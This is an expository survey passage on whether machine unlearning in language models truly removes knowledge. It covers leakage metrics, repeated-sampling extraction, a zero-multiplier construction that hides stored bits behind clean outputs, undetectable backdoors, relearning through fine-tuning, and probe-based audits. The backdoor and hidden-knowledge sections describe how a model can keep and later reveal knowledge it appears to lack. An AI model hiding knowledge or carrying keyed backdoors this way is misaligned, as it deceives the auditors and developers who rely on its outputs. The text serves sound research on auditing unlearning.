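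Glukhov and colleagues' leakage measure compares the attacker's beliefs before and after the conversation. For each harmful answer, it multiplies the final belief by the logarithm of the factor by which that belief grew, then adds up the results. Mutual information would count every change of belief, including one that leaves the attacker certain of a harmless answer. The researchers see no reason to penalize a model for that, so they count only the harmful answers. Because the measure weights by final belief, an attacker whose confidence in a harmful answer rises from 10% to 90% scores 2.9 bits, while one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.03, although both beliefs grew ninefold.

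An information-censorship mechanism keeps the average of this measure below a limit ε, whatever questions the attacker asks and for every set of initial beliefs in a declared class. If the mechanism guarantees ε for one answer, then k answers leak at most k × ε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term covers answers that are informative only in combination. For example, if one answer is an encrypted message and another is its key, either alone reveals nothing, but together they reveal the message.

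To show that such a mechanism is possible, Glukhov and colleagues propose one that gives the model's real reply with some probability and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty one. The probability is ε, the limit on leakage per answer, divided by the largest average leak that any single question can cause. Suppose that largest leak is 5 bits and the developer allows a total of 0.5 bits over 100 independent answers. Then ε is 0.005 bits, and the model gives its real reply to one question in 1,000 on average. An attacker who asks 100 times still has a 9.5% chance of receiving at least one real reply.

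Legitimate users lose as much as attackers, since the mechanism doesn't distinguish between them. A more general theorem in the paper limits what an honest user can learn under any such mechanism. The limit is tight when the user's question and the attacker's have the same answer, and looser when useful knowledge is separate from harmful knowledge. That seems right for biology, where a student and an attacker may need the same fact.

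The mechanism also leaves the model's weights alone. It would count as suppression even if it worked perfectly.

### Asking the same question again

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually draw tokens at random. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much leaks when someone asks the same question k times. Each question is scored by the most revealing of its k answers, and the scores are averaged over questions.

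One test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. A small Llama model learned about all 200 and then had to forget 20. A second model scored each answer 1 if it implied the correct answer and 0 if it didn't.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
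| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO, a common method, trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. BLUR-NPO is a variant that balances forgetting and retaining in a more structured way. RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers from the model, finds the ones that leak and adds them to the forget set.

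They conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the third row weakens that conclusion considerably. The retrained model never saw the 20 authors, yet within 128 attempts it answered 62% of the questions correctly, presumably by guessing. NPO exceeds this reference by 0.12 after 128 samples and by 0.04 after one. That is evidence of a leak, but a much smaller one than 0.745 suggests. *Leak It* (2026) found the same pattern with real documents, where drawing more samples recovered more text from documents both inside and outside the training data.

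The scorer also has the right answer, which an attacker usually lacks. An attacker with 128 different answers and no way to check them has learned little, but if each can be tried as a password, only one needs to be right. Leak@k is therefore a good measure of risk when guesses are easy to check, but it doesn't measure information.

RULE has the opposite problem of scoring too low. Its score of 0.041, against 0.622 for a model that never had the knowledge, fits suppression better than removal. A model that gives the right answer far less often than an ignorant model is avoiding it, and the avoidance can itself be a clue, as with the model that always gives the wrong valve setting. The clue is fainter with open-ended questions because there are many wrong answers. RULE also trained on the test questions.

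The experiments show most convincingly that averages can hide leakage. The NPO model answered 19% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding and an average of 20.5% under random sampling. But the 81% of questions that looked safe under greedy decoding leaked in about one sample in nine. The other 19% leaked less often than before, and the two changes nearly cancelled, so anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that sampling made no difference.

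*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) avoids this by expressing risk as the number of trials needed to extract a text. A text with measure b takes at least 2^b trials to extract, and b = 0 for a text that the model produces on the first greedy attempt. This is easier to use than an average number of bits when choosing a query limit.

### What a limit over all prompts would certify

Software can enforce a leakage limit if it controls how the model chooses each token. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) do this in *Answer-Only Disclosure* for a user whose device holds a private document while a cloud model helps write the answer. For each token, the device measures how far its probabilities diverge from those of a public reference, computed without the document, and deducts the divergence from a budget. Once the budget is used up, tokens come from the reference alone. The resulting limit on mutual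 information holds whatever the cloud operator already believes, and even if the operator cheats. The budgets of successive answers add up.

Limiting leakage severely reduces usefulness. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a budget of 4 nats still allows a 34% chance of guessing it. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 requires a budget of 0.006 nats. On mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, the smaller of two device models reached 77% accuracy with no limit, using an average of 72 nats per answer. With a budget of 16 nats, accuracy fell to about 1%. That budget kept a planted code out of the answer in all 48 extraction attempts, but a budget that large can't guarantee protection for such a short secret.

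Applying this to unlearning would require a reference model that never had the removed knowledge, and a developer who had one of equal quality could deploy it instead.

Even without such enforcement, a proven limit over all prompts would have to apply to whole answers, since 0.01 bits per token can become 5 bits over 500 tokens. It would also have to hold after any earlier conversation and specify which signals the attacker sees, because returning token probabilities changes what each answer reveals. The query limit would have to cover all users together, since attackers can open several accounts and pool the results. If a service answers a million queries, keeping the chance of extracting the 100-bit key below 1 in 1,000 requires a leak of less than a ten-millionth of a bit per answer.

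*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) gives bounds that allow any number of adaptive prompts and limit only how many guesses the attacker may submit. They rest on differential privacy, a property of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model, so they constrain the released model itself, whereas a per-query bound constrains only its answers. A per-query bound certifies a frozen model behind a query limit, and it stops applying as soon as someone fine-tunes the model, because the answers then come from different weights.

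## Can a model with clean outputs still hold the knowledge?

Even if a perfect output-level bound guaranteed that nobody could learn anything about the forget set from any number of prompts, the model's weights could still hold all of that information.

### From the forget set to the answers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, describe unlearning as a chain in which each stage depends on the forget set only through the stage before it:

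Y ↔ forget set → trained weights → unlearned weights → outputs.

Y is whatever the attacker wants to know about the forget set, such as the valve setting, and the outputs are the model's responses to a list of queries. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(Y; outputs) ≤ I(forget set; outputs) ≤ I(forget set; unlearned weights).

An output-level bound limits how much information a model's outputs carry about the forget set, and a weight-level bound limits how much its weights carry. If the unlearned weights carry at most 5 bits about the forget set, an attacker can't extract more than 5 bits with any list of prompts. But if the outputs carry 0 bits, the weights could still carry any amount.

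Golatkar and colleagues show in their 2019 paper that a weight-level bound also limits anything an attacker computes from the weights, including the model's answers to prompts both before and after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues the opposite, that developers should certify outputs and leave the weights alone. One of its reasons is that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. This is true when the change is measured as numerical distance, but the paper wrongly extends the objection to certified indistinguishability. If the unlearned weights have the same distribution as the reference model's, the outputs do too. Its other reason is that people use models by giving them inputs and reading the outputs. That is a good reason for a model behind a company's interface, but not for one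 whose weights people can download.

### A thousand bits behind a zero

We can add a small side branch to a reference model that never had the removed knowledge. The branch stores 1,000 random bits, each set by a fair coin toss, as weights s₁ to s₁₀₀₀ that are either +1 or −1. When a user asks for bit number i, the branch adds m × sᵢ to the reference model's output, where the multiplier m is a single weight. On any other prompt it adds nothing.

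While m is 1, the sign of the added number gives away the bit. Now set m to 0. Every output equals the reference model's, on every prompt, to the last decimal place. Someone who questions the model forever is exactly as uncertain about the bits as before:

I(bits; outputs) = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

Someone who opens the weight file can read the bits directly and has no uncertainty left:

I(bits; weights) = 1,000 − 0 = 1,000.

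The attacker can restore every answer by changing m back to 1. The number 1 contains no information about the coin tosses, so all 1,000 bits must have come from the weights.

The output-level bound in this example is already zero, so tightening it or extending it to more prompts can't close the gap. The result would be the same however much the branch could store, even a whole textbook.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. The last hidden layer of any model whose outputs look satisfactory can be widened so that it also computes everything the original model's last hidden layer computed. If the weights from these extra features to the output are zero, the outputs stay the same. So does every score that can be calculated from them, including accuracy on the forget set, the success of attacks that query the model, and the distance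 from a retrained model's answers.

This proof requires an architecture with room for the extra features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention a case without that room, in which the hidden features are fixed and known in advance and training sets only the final linear layer. If such a model has n features, its outputs on n independent inputs determine every weight, so clean outputs do imply clean weights. This case doesn't apply to language models, because training sets the weights in all their layers.

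### The null space

In their 2020 paper, Golatkar and colleagues calculate both kinds of bound for a method that shifts the weights toward the reference model's and then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining difference. Let Δw be that difference and Σ the covariance of the noise, which describes how large the noise is in each direction. If the reference model gets the same noise, the weight-level ("white-box") bound in nats is the average of

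½ Δwᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δw.

This is half the squared distance between the two sets of weights, measured in units of the noise. The output-level ("black-box") bound has the same form:

½ Δfᵀ (J Σ Jᵀ)⁻¹ Δf.

Here Δf is the difference between the two models' outputs on the attacker's queries, and J measures how strongly each output responds to each weight, so J Σ Jᵀ describes the resulting noise in the outputs. This version assumes that the noise is small enough for the outputs to respond linearly, and that both models respond in the same way. The published formulas omit the ½, which only makes them looser, and include a term for unequal noise.

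The white-box and black-box bounds can differ widely, even for a network with two weights. Suppose both weights are 0 in the reference model, and 3 and −3 in the unlearned one, with noise of variance 1 on each. The white-box bound is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9 nats. If the attacker's query returns the sum of the two weights, both models return 0 plus the same distribution of noise, so the black-box bound is 0 nats.

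When an output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it. The null space is the set of all weight changes that leave the outputs the same. A large network has far more weights than any test has outputs, so its null space is very large. Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on 500 pictures and then removed the influence of 25 of them. The unlearned weights were often far from the reference model's even when the outputs were close. The black-box bound for one query was also much smaller than the white-box bound at the same accuracy.

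The null space depends on which queries the attacker uses. Suppose another query returns the difference between the two weights, divided by 100. The unlearned model answers 0.06 and the reference model 0. The division also shrinks the noise, to a standard deviation of about 0.014, so this small gap is more than four times the noise and the black-box bound is 9 nats again. An attacker using what Golatkar and colleagues call adversarial queries can look for inputs on which the noise barely affects the output, and nearly identical outputs can then reveal a great deal. In their experiments, querying with the forgotten pictures revealed more than querying with other pictures. To exploit a gap of 0.06, though, an attacker needs precise numerical outputs, and a chatbot user who sees only words would have to repeat the question many times.

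Golatkar and colleagues consider the white-box bound too strict for some purposes, because a model's position in the null space doesn't affect its behavior. This holds as long as nobody changes the weights. In the multiplier network, all 1,000 stored weights are in the null space while m is 0, because changing them doesn't affect any output. Setting m to 1 takes them all out of the null space. Fine-tuning can therefore expose a hidden difference between two models, and the part of the white-box bound that seems unnecessary covers an attacker who fine-tunes. Golatkar and colleagues also acknowledge that merely hiding information from the outputs "is not proper forgetting".

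### Could unlimited queries reveal the weights?

Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who could query a model infinitely many times could always choose inputs that reveal the exact value of every weight. If so, unlimited black-box access would reveal as much as having the weights themselves. They liken an answer to this question to the Kalman decomposition in control theory, which splits a system into the parts an observer can work out from its inputs and outputs and the parts that stay hidden.

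The multiplier network shows that "always" is too strong, which settles the question as they put it. With m at 0, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the store give the same answers to every possible prompt. But that network was designed to make a point, and the question is still interesting for networks produced by ordinary training. An attacker working on one of those would first have to determine from a sample of answers how the model responds to every other input, and then work out the weights from that complete description.

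The first step is possible for some networks. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network has q weights and is built entirely from analytic functions, which are very smooth, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine its outputs on all others. For a network the size of GPT-2 Large, that means about 1.5 billion exact outputs. For networks built from ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, no finite number of outputs is enough, because three hidden neurons can produce a spike narrow enough to fit between whichever inputs the attacker has tried. These results also assume the attacker can enter arbitrary real numbers, whereas a chatbot user can enter only tokens.

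Researchers have studied the second step for decades. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the file but not the function, but such a swap hides nothing. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), Charles Fefferman proved that for networks using the smooth function tanh, the function generically determines the weights apart from such rearrangements. The paper excludes networks with "spurious nodes", which can be deleted without changing any output. The multiplier network's side branch consists of such nodes.

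Networks without dead branches can also pose a problem. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that almost every ReLU architecture has a region of weight settings where the function a network computes determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. The paper also constructs regions where the function doesn't determine the weights, even though no neuron can be removed. Its theorems don't establish which kind of region training leads to.

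Practical attacks have made progress on small parts of models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) reports an attack that recovers the effective weights of one complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. The attacker knows the architecture and chooses the queries, and the block has no mechanism for encoding word order.

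Even a favorable theorem about typical networks would probably do little for unlearning. A theorem that holds "generically" allows exceptions that randomly chosen weights would never hit, such as a multiplier of exactly zero. But unlearning pushes the weights toward settings where the outputs show no trace of the forget set, which is where exceptions are most likely. A multiplier close to zero is almost as bad. If m were a trillionth, exact outputs would reveal all 1,000 bits, but no real service reports its probabilities to enough decimal places for anyone to notice.

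### Behavior that no test can find

The multiplier network's outputs are clean, but another model's outputs can look clean only because nobody has tried the right prompt. More testing doesn't always solve this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer who hides a backdoor in a classifier, letting anyone with a secret key change its decision by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no tester without the key can find, in a practical amount of time, even one input where the altered version and the original disagree. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor stays undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data.

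The theorems are about classifiers, but a similar problem seems to arise in unlearning. A language model could keep the removed knowledge and reveal it only when the prompt contains a key. An output-level bound that held for all prompts would rule this out, because a prompt containing the key would violate it. But nobody could establish that bound by trying prompts, however cleverly chosen. It would have to follow from how the developer built the model.

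Fine-tuning also can't be relied on to expose hidden behavior. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into a somewhat larger one that computes the same function but whose weights don't change under gradient descent, the standard training method, regardless of the training data or loss. An attacker could still modify the weights another way, but a test that relied on ordinary fine-tuning would not reveal any hidden behavior.

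### Would ordinary unlearning leave a hidden store?

An obvious reply is that honest developers don't install secret branches or keys. They run gradient descent on a loss, which is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by chance.

For locks, a theorem supports the reply. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples, then a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The argument does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, where the trainer tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. The defender also needs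 examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get, and the theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting whether one exists.

A zero multiplier is different, because it needs no secret and gradient descent can produce one by accident. Suppose the side branch starts with m at 1 and is trained to output zero on all 1,000 questions, with half the sum of the squared outputs as the loss. Because m affects all 1,000 outputs and each stored weight affects only one, the gradient on m starts out 1,000 times as large as the gradient on any stored weight. If the training steps are very small, m² and the sum of the squared stored weights fall by equal amounts, so when m² has fallen from 1 to 0, the sum has fallen from 1,000 to 999. Each stored weight has shrunk by 0.05% and kept its sign, so all 1,000 bits are still there. Training then stops because the loss is zero. If someone later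 fine-tunes the model on ten of the bits, m rises again and the other 990 come back as well.

This calculation shows that suppression can be the easiest way for gradient descent to satisfy a loss that depends only on outputs. It assumes a network in which one number controls access to everything, and whether real networks have anything similar is an empirical question.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that some models with clean outputs still hold the knowledge. They trained image classifiers on data in which 1% of the pictures carried a hidden trigger, teaching the classifiers to give triggered pictures a label chosen by the attacker. They then edited one layer, either the last or a middle one, to remove the directions that distinguished triggered pictures from normal ones. The trigger's success rate fell from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%, depending on the type of trigger,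 and accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. After the last-layer edit, one training step on 120 normal and 8 triggered pictures brought the success rate back to 76–100%. In a classifier that had never had the trigger, the same step left the rate at 1–2%, so 8 pictures were not enough to teach the trigger from scratch. After the middle-layer edit, the trigger took five steps to return.

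The comparison is convincing for the last-layer edit, but that is an unusually easy case because the edit can't change anything stored in earlier layers. The outputs were also not perfectly clean, and the team tested no language models.

A model can also pass the usual output tests without having clean outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports that an image classifier unlearned with SCRUB scored 0% on the forgotten class, the same as a retrained classifier. But a test for whether a picture was in the training data scored 40% on the unlearned classifier and 26% on the retrained one. When removed knowledge returns in such a model, some of it may have been detectable in the outputs all along.

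To show that ordinary unlearning leaves no hidden knowledge, a developer would need to fine-tune the unlearned model and a reference model in the same way and find that the removed knowledge returns no faster in the unlearned model. The test would need more than one kind of fine-tuning, because one method may recover knowledge that another misses. Results on small image classifiers don't necessarily carry over to facts that a language model learned from thousands of documents.

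To rule out a deliberate backdoor, the developer would also need a trustworthy record of how the model was made. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving the right training program ran on the right data isn't enough, because in their construction the trainer can plant a backdoor just by choosing the random numbers used in training. The record must therefore show where the random numbers came from, which an outsider can't reconstruct from the finished weights.

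## Does information in the hidden states show that the weights remember?

A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer computes at one position in the text, and later layers build on it to produce the output. Someone with access to the weights can record hidden states and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as the answer to a question. If the probe produces an answer that the unlearned model no longer gives, that answer is sometimes still stored in the weights, but it can also come from the prompt, which affects the hidden states too, or from what the probe learned during its own training.

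*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It presents a theorem, probe experiments on three benchmarks and an unlearning method that trains against probes.

### A direction the output layer ignores

A language model's final linear layer, W, turns the last hidden state, R, into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving R in some direction v raises all the scores equally, the output doesn't change. Reisizadeh and colleagues call v "ε-insensitive" if, apart from such a common shift, moving R one unit along v changes no score by more than ε.

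Let S be the correct answer, C the prompt plus any answer tokens so far, and Z the next token. The position of R along v has an average μ_S, which depends on the correct answer, and some leftover noise ζ with variance τ². The theorem has two parts, both in nats:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is. If ε is zero, the second line allows no leakage at the output, while the first can still guarantee an arbitrarily large amount of information in the hidden state. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that a method can remove knowledge from a model's outputs but leave it in the hidden states. This is correct, and the multiplier network is an example, but the theorem doesn't prove it for language models.

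No ordinary language model meets both of the theorem's conditions on the noise ζ, which must follow a bell curve and be independent of the prompt and the correct answer. A transformer, the standard design for language models, computes R from the prompt without any randomness, so the prompt and the correct answer together determine ζ. ζ can then be independent of them only if it never varies, but a quantity that follows a bell curve does vary.

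The lower bound also vanishes for most secrets of practical interest. A valve setting has two possible values, so μ_S has at most two, and the entropy power of a quantity with finitely many values is zero. The guarantee is then ½ ln 1 = 0, as it is for any written answer of limited length. This defect is easy to repair. If the two settings put the hidden state at +1 and −1 along v, and independent noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a reader who checks only the sign is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. The hidden state then carries almost the full bit, even though the theorem's lower bound is 0.

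More seriously, neither line measures memory. The second line measures how much the next token reveals about the correct answer to someone who already has the prompt and can work out everything it implies. In the model's chain of computation, the correct answer is connected to the token only through the prompt, so I(S;Z|C) is zero for every model, even one that answers every question correctly.

The first line doesn't hold the prompt fixed, so the information it counts can come from the prompt alone. By the data-processing inequality, a hidden state can't carry more information about the correct answer than the prompt does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this point about BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A hidden state also carries no less information than the prompt, because different prompts give different final hidden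 states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost surely holds for a transformer with smooth components and random starting weights, both before training and after any finite number of steps. They also found no two prompts with the same final hidden state in billions of comparisons on six models.

A hidden state therefore identifies the prompt, and I(S;R) equals I(S;C) whether the model is original, unlearned, retrained or untrained. If a benchmark has one correct answer per question, the hidden states of all four models contain complete information about the answer for a reader who already knows the answer to each question.

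If a change in the hidden state moves none of the output layer's scores by more than η, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is at most ½η² nats. With an ε of 0.01 and two hidden states 2 units apart along v, η is 0.02 and the bound is 0.0002 nats. The bound requires no assumption about noise. It shows that an output layer can hide a difference between hidden states, but not that any unlearning method works this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that current methods do so "primarily through decoder insensitivity", but they report no measurement of ε for a trained model. If a probe reads an earlier layer, the layers after it could be hiding the difference instead.

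Such mismatches occur in ordinary training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, early in the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could detect from the hidden state whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output layer expressed it. The probe and the output layer used different directions in the hidden state. But *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work that found almost no gap between internal states and outputs on the knowledge tests MMLU and ARC. A large gap in an unlearned model would therefore be informative, provided the probe measures the model's knowledge.

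### Answers from the middle of the model

For their probe, Reisizadeh and colleagues copy the unlearned model's output layer, attach the copy to one layer at a time, and train it on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers. They test it on the other 20%. The probe computes its scores with a linear layer, as do the earlier linear probes they contrast it with. It differs because it has to generate the answer, whereas the earlier probes only had to select from a few options. It is also large, since a matrix the shape of Llama 2 7B's output layer has about 131 million weights.

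They ran the probe on three benchmarks. For TOFU, the forget set was 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and the model was a Llama with about a billion weights. In MUSE-News, from *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the task is to make Llama 2 7B forget BBC articles. One of its scores, verbatim recall, compares the model's continuation of an article's opening with the real text. Another compares the model's answers to questions about the articles with the correct answers. Both are based on word overlap and range from 0 to 100. The third benchmark was the biology part of WMDP, rewritten as open questions for Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, with another language model judging the answers.

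On TOFU, almost every method leaked more through the hidden states than through the outputs. On MUSE-News, the outputs reproduced almost none of the articles, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount. One question was in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted his stag party. Models unlearned with three different methods produced 2004, 2000 and 2001, but a probe on layer 28 of each one gave the correct answer, 2005.

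On WMDP, how much hazardous knowledge a model appears to retain depends on the probe. RMU, which pushes the hidden states for forget texts away from their old positions, reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 25% for guessing. In earlier work, RMU had also done well against linear probes that chose among the options. But when the probe had to write the answer, RMU leaked substantially more than expected from its multiple-choice score. Three other methods had output scores near zero, yet the probes still recovered hazardous content from them.

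In these experiments, nobody attached the same probe to a reference model that had never seen the forget set, so it is unclear how much of each score that model would also produce. The split between training and test questions is also a problem. The TOFU set has 20 questions per author, and Reisizadeh and colleagues don't mention using different authors for training and testing, so for each test question the probe probably trained on about 16 others about the same person. Someone who has read that an author's novels are all set in Kuwait can make a good guess at where the author was born.

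The samples are also small. MUSE-News supplied 100 questions, leaving 20 for testing. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) questions whether this benchmark supports robust conclusions, because its tests cover so little of the text the model must forget.

### What PARS achieved

The same team's unlearning method, PARS, adds adversarial training to NPO. It trains probes at four layers to reproduce the forget texts, and trains the model to make those probes fail while keeping its performance on the retain set. This adds about two hours to a training run that otherwise takes one or two.

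Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set to see whether the knowledge would come back. These are the MUSE-News scores for six of the models, where lower means less recall. GradDiff rewards errors on the forget set and accuracy on the retain set. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

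| Model | Verbatim recall | Verbatim recall after relearning | Answers to questions | Answers to questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS resisted best, but by less than stated in the paper's introduction. According to the introduction, its reductions relative to SAM after relearning were 61% for verbatim recall and 19% for questions, but the figures in the table give 35% and 10%. For TOFU, the introduction lists "perfect" forgetting and an 82.7% cut in leakage over 64 samples. In the results, the model's answers still implied the correct one for 13.0% of questions, compared with 26.7% for the original model, and leakage over 64 samples fell from 84.3% to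 73.7%, a cut of 13%.

The abstract also says that PARS outperforms every other method under relearning, but on TOFU it tied with NPO at 20.4%. PARS rose by 7.4 percentage points to reach that figure, and NPO by 1.8.

The fine-tuning appears to have done more than revive old knowledge. In the table, GradDiff and SimNPO ended with higher verbatim recall than the original model had before unlearning. Some of that recall must be new learning, because the attack trained on part of the text used for scoring. Without a reference model that had gone through the same 75 steps, we can't tell how much of PARS's 26.8 was memory. A held-out relearning test would better separate memory from new learning.

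Very low scores are suspicious here, as they were for RULE in the Leak@k experiments. Two news articles on the same subject share many common words, so a model that had never read the article but continued it in ordinary English would probably score well above 0.3. Lee and colleagues count such "over-unlearning" as a failure, and PARS has this problem on TOFU, where it scored −104.6 on a detector that gave the original model −1.8 and the other methods between −3 and −7. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as a success, but so extreme a score would be a very clear signal to someone trying to find out which texts a developer had removed.

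PARS also leaked knowledge through its outputs. In the Leak@k experiments, a model retrained without the 20 authors answered 62% of the questions within 128 attempts, while PARS reached 74% within 64. Unless the two tests differed in a way the papers don't make obvious, PARS left some of the knowledge in place.

### Information that a limited reader can use

The mutual information in the theorem fails as a measure of memory because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text would, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them, even though they are nearly worthless to anyone else.

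Usable information counts only what a declared class of predictors, V, can extract:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, −log p(Y), that any predictor in V can achieve after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because processing, such as decoding a message or applying a neural network layer, can make information easier to use. A probe may therefore predict the answer better from layer 28 than from layer 8, even though layer 28 can't contain more information about it.

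Suppose a removed document lists the settings of 1,000 valves, each decided by a coin toss. A linear probe is trained on 800 of the valves to predict a valve's setting from the model's hidden state when the model is asked about that valve. Even a model that never saw the document has a different hidden state for every valve. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe can generally fit any list of 800 settings, so a perfect score on those valves doesn't show that the weights hold the settings. On the other 200, a probe trained on a model that never saw the document is right about half the time. But if the weights hold the settings and the model represents "open" in a similar way for every valve, the probe can learn that representation from the 800 and apply it to the 200. Only the probe's score on facts outside its training data can therefore show that the weights supplied any of the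 information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, another early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorize. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large gap between the real-label and random-label scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the same control.

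Pimentel and colleagues object that researchers should always use the strongest probe available, because a probe's score only gives a lower limit on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. This is right for estimating the total mutual information, but as they point out, the hidden states' total is the same as the prompt's, so it is the wrong quantity to estimate for unlearning. Their other proposal, to subtract the information a control provides, is more useful here. They found that BERT contained at most 12% more information about grammatical relations than a control given only the word.

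*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general form, which is the information a reader can use beyond what another variable supplies. For unlearning, the natural choice for that variable is a reference model's hidden state on the same question. The comparison is necessary even with held-out facts, because real facts are not random. For example, an author's name suggests a nationality, and a probe can learn that pattern from a model that was never trained on text about the author.

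Xu, Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample, which is rarely possible for ordinary mutual information in high dimensions. The guarantee is weak at the sample sizes used here. With the 320 TOFU examples used to train the probe, and probabilities that never fall below 1%, the sampling error alone can reach 1.3 nats at 90% confidence, more than the 0.69 nats in one valve setting. The bound also includes an error term that grows with the flexibility of the probe.

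### Two audits with a retrained model

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) does include a reference model. It uses partial information decomposition, which splits the information two sources provide about a target into what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and what is available only by combining them. The sources are the hidden states of the original and unlearned models for the same input, and the target is whether that input belongs to the forget set. The paper calls information that only the original provides "unlearned knowledge" and information that both provide "residual knowledge".

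Estimating the residual part involves training a linear probe on each model's final hidden layer to recognize forget-set inputs, while pushing the two probes to make the same predictions. For an 8-billion-weight Llama on TOFU, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08, out of a possible 1 bit. A model retrained without the forget set had only 0.002 bits, which shows that these probes couldn't recognize forget-set inputs from the wording of the questions alone and makes the other figures meaningful.

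The audit also seems to predict how well attacks work. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models from three families on a few harmless examples, which can't have taught them the removed facts. Residual knowledge correlated with the attack's success at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the family. For a standard detector of training data, the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.51.

The exact numbers of bits are less reliable. By definition, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to what the original model's hidden state reveals, so their sum should not depend on the unlearning method. But in the Llama results it rises from 0.63 for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so the figures are better read as a ranking.

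Even the ranking only reflects how hard it is to tell that a question about an author belongs to the forget set, not whether the model still holds the answer. RMU came out best in this audit, but in the TOFU tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues it leaked answers to 96.7% of questions within 64 samples, more than the original model did. Both results can be correct, since a model can make forget-set questions hard to recognize and still hold the answers.

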